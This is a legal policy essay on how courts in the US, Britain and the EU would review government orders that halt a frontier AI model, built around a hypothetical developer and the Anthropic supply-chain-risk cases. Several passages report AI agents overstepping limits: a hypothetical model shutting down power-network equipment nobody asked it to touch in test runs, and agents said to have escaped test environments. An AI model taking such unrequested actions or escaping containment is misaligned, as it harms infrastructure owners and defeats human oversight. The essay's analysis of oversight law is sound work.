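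*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city's law that let the mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on the pavement, on whatever terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Court held that giving him this discretion without standards was unconstitutional because he could use it to punish newspapers he disliked, and nobody could tell whether he had. It also held that a newspaper could challenge the law without first applying for a permit.

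A government version of Tillbrook's clearance rule would fail the *Freedman* test because it has no deadline. An exception for "unacceptable risk" would be hard to defend under *Lakewood*. But *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxed the procedural limits for permit rules that apply regardless of what people want to say, such as those for large gatherings in parks. Officials would argue that a rule based on a model's hacking ability is that kind of rule. These limits don't apply to Tillbrook's own review board, since the First Amendment restrains only the government.

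### Whether publishing weights is speech

The nearest precedent is *Bernstein*, a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and he sued after the State Department said he needed an arms-export licence. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite it.

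Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.) In their account, the appeals court in *Bernstein* protected source code because people read it, and excluded object code, which only a machine can use. No one can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of weights, so the weights are more like a machine part than a written work.

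There is a serious argument that the Constitution protects publishing model weights as speech. It protects recorded music, even though nobody reads the numbers in a music file any more than they read a model's weights. Researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study how models work, as Bernstein wanted people to study his program. The Supreme Court said in a 2011 case about pharmacy records that creating and sharing information is speech.

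But weights, unlike a music file, can be used to break into a power station. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York held that a program for copying protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The most likely result for weights is the same, though no appeals court seems to have ruled on them. The government would have to show that a restriction served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than it needed to.

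An order barring people from publishing research about a model would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof of a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A drafter should treat the service, the weights and the written research separately, and restrict the research last, if at all.

### Security judgments and secret evidence

Judges defer more to officials on national security, because officials have to act on predictions and know things that judges don't. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would cut off TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the law restricted speech but upheld it unanimously. The Court accepted Congress's concern that China could obtain the data of the app's roughly 170 million American users, and didn't require the government to prove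 that China had already done so.

The justices said they had relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this and wrote that he had serious reservations about the secret filings.

That victory is a limited precedent for a Commerce Secretary, because TikTok lost to a specific law that Congress had passed after hearings and briefings. The general emergency powers used against it in 2020 had failed. Courts' deference on security also has limits. The government won *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about aid to terrorist groups, but the Supreme Court still said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

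Judges can read classified evidence in private, without the company or its lawyers. This protects sources, but the company can't point out mistakes. If a secret report says that Tillbrook can still alter copies of its model on customers' computers, only Tillbrook's engineers are likely to know whether that is true. Congress could require an unclassified summary detailed enough for the company to answer, or let a lawyer with security clearance see the full report on the company's behalf.

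### Anthropic's supply-chain litigation

Two courts have applied most of these rules to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they reached opposite results.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic sued over one in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

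In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the statute covers | Sabotage or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
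| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it argued openly over a contract | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Are the reasons sound? | No, they appear to be a pretext | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice first | Yes, it could respond afterwards |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the failed contract talks |
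| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stands |

Lin's ruling relies heavily on how little the government had on file to support its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael's main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government dropped that point and argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic hostile in the memo, Michael emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal.

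The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law required. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the file contained no discussion of such measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because a proper assessment might have changed the decision.

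The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute. It held that "manipulate" doesn't imply bad intentions, so what mattered was what a supplier did to its product, not why, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and worried that a defence system relying on it might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

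The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its views or making a contract decision, which is a question about his motives and has the same answer under either statute. They disagreed about urgency too. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the ruling and reports that the majority excused the lack of earlier notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months. The majority's best defence is that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of new contracts immediately but needed time to replace it where it was already installed.

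On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Military contractors have to treat the surviving designation as binding until the request succeeds, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban.

Under the majority's reading of "manipulate," an AI law that allowed the government to stop anyone who "may manipulate" a model could apply to every developer, because all training changes how a model behaves. Congress should name the harmful result it wants to prevent.

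### Remedies and the value of a late win

A judge who finds a decision unlawful usually cancels it. She can also issue an injunction, an order that forbids officials from carrying out the decision or repeating it. Lin did both, because cancelling Hegseth's designation would not have stopped agencies from following the President's separate instruction.

Sometimes a judge leaves a faulty decision in force while the agency corrects it, depending on how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. In 2012 a federal appeals court left a faulty air-pollution decision in place because cancelling it could have led to blackouts. Hesai won its case in August but stayed on the Pentagon's list because the court had found only procedural errors. A judge who feared that Tillbrook's model might attack a power station would have a strong reason to leave the order stopping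 it in force. A ruling that the official had no power to stop the model would help Tillbrook more than a ruling that she had explained her decision badly, because she couldn't fix a lack of power by writing a better explanation.

The speed of a court case may matter more to a developer than the final result. The table shows how much of a model's benefit would be lost if a stop order lasted as long as Anthropic waited after suing on 9 March. The calculation again treats the benefit as spread evenly over a year.

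| Ruling | Days after suing | Benefit lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block in California | 17 | 5% |
| Temporary block refused in Washington | 30 | 8% |
| Final ruling in California | 171 | 47% |
| Final ruling in Washington | 200 | 55% |

The real loss would be worse for a frontier model, which is worth most before competitors catch up. Tillbrook also couldn't recover the money, because the APA doesn't allow damages.

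For this reason, the fight over a temporary block can decide the case in practice. The company has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm no later ruling can repair, and that a block is fair to the other side and the public. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, though it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a military conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). A developer facing a stop order over cyberattacks should expect the same comparison.

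Even a ruling as quick as the fastest of these would barely have helped with Fable 5. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and won a temporary block 17 days later, it would have had the model back on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls.

Delay can also hurt the government. After the Supreme Court sent the census decision back in June 2019, the Commerce Department could in theory have given an honest reason and tried again. But the forms had to go to the printer, so the administration dropped the citizenship question. An official facing a deadline has the most to gain from getting the order right the first time.

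### Rewriting a stop order for Tillbrook

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has become law in its July form. On 1 March 2027, the Secretary of Commerce sends Tillbrook this order about its flaw-finding model:

> Under my national security authority and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, I order Tillbrook to stop providing its model to anyone until further notice. Tillbrook must not publish the model, its weights or any description of how it works. The government has information that the model presents an unacceptable risk. Tillbrook's chief executive has repeatedly attacked this administration's AI policy and cannot be trusted to manage that risk. Any breach will lead to civil and criminal penalties.

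The model may well be dangerous, but almost every phrase gives Tillbrook an argument.

| What the order says | How Tillbrook would attack it |
|---|---|
| "My national security authority" | It names no statute, and she has no general power of this kind |
| The emergency powers act | It covers foreign transactions, and most of Tillbrook's customers are American; it also excludes informational materials |
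| "Until further notice" | The FRONTIER Act limits a first order to 45 days |
| No "description of how it works" | It bans ordinary research and discussion |
| "Has information" | It gives the judge no evidence to connect to the decision |
| "Unacceptable risk" | This is not the test in the Act |
| "Repeatedly attacked this administration's AI policy" | It is close to a confession of retaliation |
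| Nothing about evidence or a reply | It denies the company a fair process |

The Secretary could have stopped the model on the same day with this order:

> Under the FRONTIER Act, I make a preliminary finding that Tillbrook's model presents an imminent catastrophic risk through cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. On 25 and 26 February, CAISI ran the public version 40 times against a copy of a power company's network. In 11 runs, the model shut down equipment that its user had not asked it to touch. CAISI estimates that one such attack could destroy more than $1 billion of property. From noon today, Tillbrook must not give anyone outside the company access to the model or its weights. Limiting access to vetted partners would not be enough, because all 11 runs began with requests that such partners routinely make. I gave no warning because the model is in public use and Tillbrook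 could have published the weights first. This order lapses on 15 April. Tillbrook receives the test logs and a summary of one classified report with this order. It may reply in writing at any time and may request a hearing by 11 March. I will lift the order early if a repaired model completes 300 of these runs without an unrequested action. By 4 March the government will ask a federal court to uphold the ban on publishing the weights, and that ban ends on 18 March unless the court agrees. This order does not limit what Tillbrook or its staff may say or publish about the model's design or the order.

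The new version cites the right law and applies its test. It ties the finding to an experiment that Tillbrook can check, and it explains why a milder measure and an earlier warning wouldn't have worked. The restart condition is also a real measurement, because a model that acted without permission in 1% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without doing so.

The promise to go to court over model weights follows *Freedman*, in case a judge decides that publishing the weights is speech. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for this, so Congress should add one.

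Tillbrook could still challenge the decision to stop the model by arguing that a copy of a network is easier to damage than a real one, or that a danger seen only in tests isn't imminent. The Secretary would have a reasonable answer to both arguments. She would have a much harder time defending the decision if her emails showed that she had made it before CAISI ran the tests.

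## How British and European courts review discretion

Tillbrook also sells its flaw-finding model in Britain and the European Union. If officials there stop it, the company has to challenge them under local law. British judges rely mainly on principles that earlier judges developed. In the EU, the starting point is the AI Act, which officials have been able to enforce against general-purpose models only since August 2026.

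### The rule against a closed mind

A British public body that decides many similar cases may adopt a policy and follow it, but it must stay willing to consider an unusual case. This is the British rule most directly relevant to a gate that has a default and an exception.

The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The government had a statutory power to give grants towards new equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each, so it received no grant for them. The company lost its case. Lord Reid accepted that a department could adopt a rule this precise if it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, a summary of the case under its other name, quotes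 him as saying that an official with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears to an application".

Lord Reid took the phrase from Lord Justice Bankes's judgment in *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd* (1919). Under that judgment, an authority may tell an applicant its policy, hear him, and then refuse him unless his case is exceptional, but it may not decide in advance to refuse a hearing to everyone who makes a certain kind of application.

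Suppose Parliament let a regulator hold AI models, and the regulator adopted a policy of holding any model with more than a 1% risk of serious harm. The developer of a model with a 1.2% risk might argue that the model would run only on hospital computers with no internet connection. The regulator could reject this argument, but it would have to consider it. Likewise, if the regulator had a policy of letting through every model below 1%, it would still have to consider a serious warning about one of them.

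The regulator can comply with little effort. It needs a place on its form for unusual facts, an official with authority to depart from the policy, and a note of why she did or didn't. It would probably fail to comply if software applied the limit automatically and nobody could overrule the software.

The rule has two limits. It doesn't apply if Parliament writes the 1% figure into the statute, because the regulator then has no discretion over that figure. It also covers only discretion that comes from a statute. Lindsay Sandiford, a British woman sentenced to death in Indonesia, challenged the government's blanket refusal to pay for lawyers abroad. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that the rule did not apply, because the power the government was using did not come from a statute.

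### Purpose, reasonableness and rights

Officials must use a power for the purpose Parliament gave it. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they received for milk. The minister could refer the complaint to a committee but refused, partly because a finding for the farmers might embarrass him. The House of Lords ordered him to reconsider because he had to use his discretion to promote the aims of the Act. He then referred the complaint, and the committee agreed with the farmers, but he rejected its advice and they received no more money.

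Ministers can't avoid this rule by pressuring a regulator. Freddie Laker planned a cheap transatlantic air service, as Lord Denning recounts in the judgment on BAILII, a free legal library. The aviation regulator licensed it. To protect British Airways, the government later issued guidance that would have ended the licence. In 1976 the Court of Appeal held that the guidance was unlawful because it contradicted the statute's aims. A minister who wanted to overturn an AI regulator's decision to clear a model would face the same limit.

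Judges also strike down a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. This standard, known as Wednesbury unreasonableness, comes from a 1947 case in which the town of Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15. The cinema challenged the condition as unreasonable and lost. The standard is hard for a challenger to meet, and a regulator's decision to stop a model after it failed 11 of 40 tests would easily survive such a challenge.

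The test is stricter if a decision interferes with a right that the Human Rights Act 1998 protects. Judges then ask whether the interference is proportionate:

- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
- Does the measure help to achieve that aim?
- Could a milder measure have achieved it?
- Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the person affected?

Companies have a right to property, which covers an existing business but not profits they only hope to make. Tillbrook would therefore have a stronger claim if officials withdrew a model already in service than if they stopped one before its release.

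The Treasury failed this stricter test after it barred British financial firms in 2009 from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it feared was helping Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court cancelled the order because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk, and had not let the bank respond before the order was made. A British judge would probably also have asked why Fable 5 was singled out, since Anthropic claimed that competitors' models could find the same flaws.

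A court can cancel even a well-founded ban if the procedure was unfair. In 1990 the High Court cancelled a ban on oral snuff because the Health Secretary had refused to show the manufacturer the expert advice behind it. A British regulator should give Tillbrook its test report, with any secret parts removed, before making a stop order final.

### How far British judges defer on security

Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 and married an Islamic State fighter. In February 2019 the Home Secretary took away her British citizenship because he believed her return would endanger national security. The Court of Appeal ruled that she could return to Britain to contest the decision, because she could not do so fairly from a detention camp.

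In 2021 the UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the lower court had wrongly replaced the Home Secretary's view of the danger with its own. He had access to intelligence advice and answered to Parliament, so judges had to respect his assessment. They could still ask whether he had misunderstood the law, ignored something important or reached a conclusion that no reasonable minister could reach. In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the court considered disputes about the facts behind such assessments and again left the assessment of danger to the minister.

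Policy Exchange, a think tank, welcomed the Begum judgment as affirming the limits of judicial power. Its argument is strongest where the decision depends on intelligence that judges rarely see. It is weaker for decisions about a frontier model, because outsiders can repeat a test of the model, which they can't do with an intelligence assessment.

British judges have also deferred to the government on security in business cases. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian shareholders, to sell a British broadband firm. The High Court upheld the order in November 2024.

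### What a British gate could rest on now

Britain still had no frontier AI statute in early December 2026. MPs confirmed this on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of power to restrict or halt a deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily.

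Another government can also cut off that access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the Institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A review body that relies on the Institute's testing could lose its evidence without any decision by the UK government.

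If British officials thought Tillbrook's model too dangerous, they could publish the Institute's findings, refuse to buy the model or ask the company to wait, though Tillbrook could lawfully say no. Under *Sandiford*, they could even have a blanket policy on such requests, because no statute would be involved.

The closest existing gate is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or attach conditions to company takeovers and purchases of sensitive assets. Officials cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The government issued nine final orders in 2025/26. It can also intervene after a deal has closed, as Travers Smith's *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) explains. Years after a Chinese company bought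 the classified-advertising site Gumtree, the government required it to set up a data security committee.

This Act would not normally cover a public release, because a release isn't a purchase. It might apply to a partner that acquired a copy of Tillbrook's weights, since software can be a sensitive asset. But a minister who used the Act only to stop the public from using a hosted model would risk a challenge under *Padfield*.

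If ministers and AI companies set up a voluntary panel to approve releases, British judges could well review its decisions. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body with no statutory powers, because the Panel was in effect doing a public job. An American court could not review the AI panel's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

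The British government's current plans fall short of creating a body that can stop an AI deployment. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures that include changes to how serious AI incidents are reported and reviewed. These changes would be made through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans included no new regulatory power. Around the start of December, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

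According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a House of Commons select committee proposes a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The proposed regulator could delay or prohibit a deployment, pause risky training and suspend a service.

### The EU AI Act's powers, step by step

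The AI Act doesn't require a company to get EU approval before it releases a general-purpose model. It imposes duties on the company and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, check through its AI Office whether the company meets them.

The European Commission may ask for documents and information. Under *Article 91*, it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, what it needs and a deadline.

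**Evaluation.** The AI Office may test the model if the answers are insufficient or if officials are investigating a systemic risk (broadly, a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code. A scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert.

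The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may request that a risk be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which is far more drastic. A court would probably demand strong evidence anyway, because EU measures must be proportionate. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

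A company that ignores a request or breaks its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is about 11 days' sales. A developer that expected a model to earn much more than that might accept a fine and keep the model on sale.

Companies also have procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act takes them from the EU's product-safety rules, which normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before officials restrict its product. Officials can act sooner in an emergency, such as when waiting would give a company time to publish a model's weights.

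The Commission "may" use each power described here, so the European default is that a model goes on sale and stays on sale unless the Commission stops it. The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to act.

The Commission's powers before a release are less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before they come out. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Tillbrook could therefore argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act.

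### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the office asked how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

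The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists companies had reported incidents, but officials had learned of some from the press. The Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

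The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but lawyers disagree about what counts as one. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and had not said whether it reported a breach in Australia, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a list of examples that includes break-ins during tests.

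By early December the Commission seemed to have used only its power to request information, and it had announced no evaluation, market restriction or fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen said that requests always come first and investigations could follow. Nobody yet knows what the Commission would do if a developer refused to withdraw a model.

### How EU judges review technical decisions

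No EU court has yet ruled on a stop order for a frontier model, but two older cases show how judges would probably approach one.

In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. Officials feared it would make human infections harder to treat. The manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued because the officials' own scientific committee had found no immediate risk, but lost in 2002. The court held that officials may act before science has proved a danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their experts' advice if they give reasons of equal scientific quality. Judges would then intervene only over a manifest error, a misuse of power or a decision clearly beyond the officials' discretion.

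*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) shows that a limited review can still be demanding. The Commission had blocked Tetra Laval, which makes drinks cartons, from taking over Sidel, which makes machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the bottle business. A lower court cancelled the decision, and the Court of Justice agreed. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion officials drew from it. The Commission's prediction depended on a chain of future events that its evidence didn't adequately support.

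Suppose the AI Office repeats CAISI's 40 tests on the copied power network and again sees 11 failures. EU judges would check whether the Office had left out any successful runs, whether the copy resembled a real network, and whether the results supported the Office's claim of large-scale danger. They wouldn't decide whether 11 failures was too many. Pfizer's case would help the Office if experts disagreed about the danger, and Tetra Laval's would help the company if the Office's prediction depended on several unlikely events happening in a row.

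### Why EU judges may rewrite a fine

A judge who finds a market restriction unlawful can cancel it but can't replace it with her own. The AI Act gives the EU's courts more power over fines, which they have "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase.

The EU treaties allow this extra power only for penalties. A fine punishes past conduct, so the company should be able to have a court reconsider the whole punishment, and a judge can correct it by changing the amount. A judge who rewrote a recall would be doing the regulator's job, because she would have to decide which safeguards would make the model safe and perhaps check them again after the next update.

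A company that challenges a fine therefore risks having the court raise it, while challenging a recall carries no such risk. In 2007 the court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF in a price-fixing case.

### Tillbrook's stop order in three systems

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law in the United States, Britain has the regulator its MPs want, and the European Commission is using the AI Act. The American, British and EU authorities each stop Tillbrook's hosted model after the same 40 tests.

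An order that cited the chief executive's attacks on government policy would be vulnerable to challenge in all three systems. American judges might find retaliation, British judges an improper purpose and EU judges a misuse of powers. An order based on the tests would probably survive in all three if it gave clear reasons and the company had a fair chance to reply. The systems differ more in who can sue and how long a case takes.

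| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillbrook's access | Can challenge a final order | Can usually sue within three months | Can sue within about two months |
| A safety group's access | Must show an injury | Often enough to have a serious interest in the issue | Almost none |
| Intensity | Judges check legal authority, reasons and evidence | Reasonableness, or proportionality where rights are affected; strong deference on security | Judges check the evidence closely but leave the technical choice to officials |
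| Speed in an earlier case | About six months for Anthropic's first final ruling | 23 months from LetterOne's order to the ruling | About a year for Tetra Laval; over three and a half for Pfizer |
| Remedy | Cancels the order; no damages under the Administrative Procedure Act | Can cancel the order, sometimes with a delay; damages for some breaches of rights | Cancels the decision; damages only for a serious breach |

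These cases are too few and too different to give reliable averages. But if the model's benefit is again spread over a year, a win after 12 months or more would recover almost none of it, so Tillbrook would need a judge to suspend the order early. Pfizer asked for an early suspension and was refused after about five months. Tillbrook would lose over 40% of the benefit in that time. EU judges can act within days in extreme cases, but they rarely treat lost money as irreparable harm, because a company can claim it back later.

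A late win is worth more in a British court than in an American one because the winner can seek damages. Bank Mellat sued the Treasury for its losses after the 2013 judgment, and the Treasury settled in 2019, ten years after the original order.

The legal systems differ more when officials leave a dangerous model on sale. A British safety group could ask a court to review the regulator's refusal to act, as the dairy farmers did in *Padfield*. In the United States, the group would have to prove an injury and overcome the presumption against reviewing inaction. In the EU, a private challenger normally has to show that a decision affects it in a way that distinguishes it from everyone else, so members of the public normally have no case over a danger that threatens everyone. The group could send its evidence to the AI Office or the scientific panel, but it couldn't make either act.
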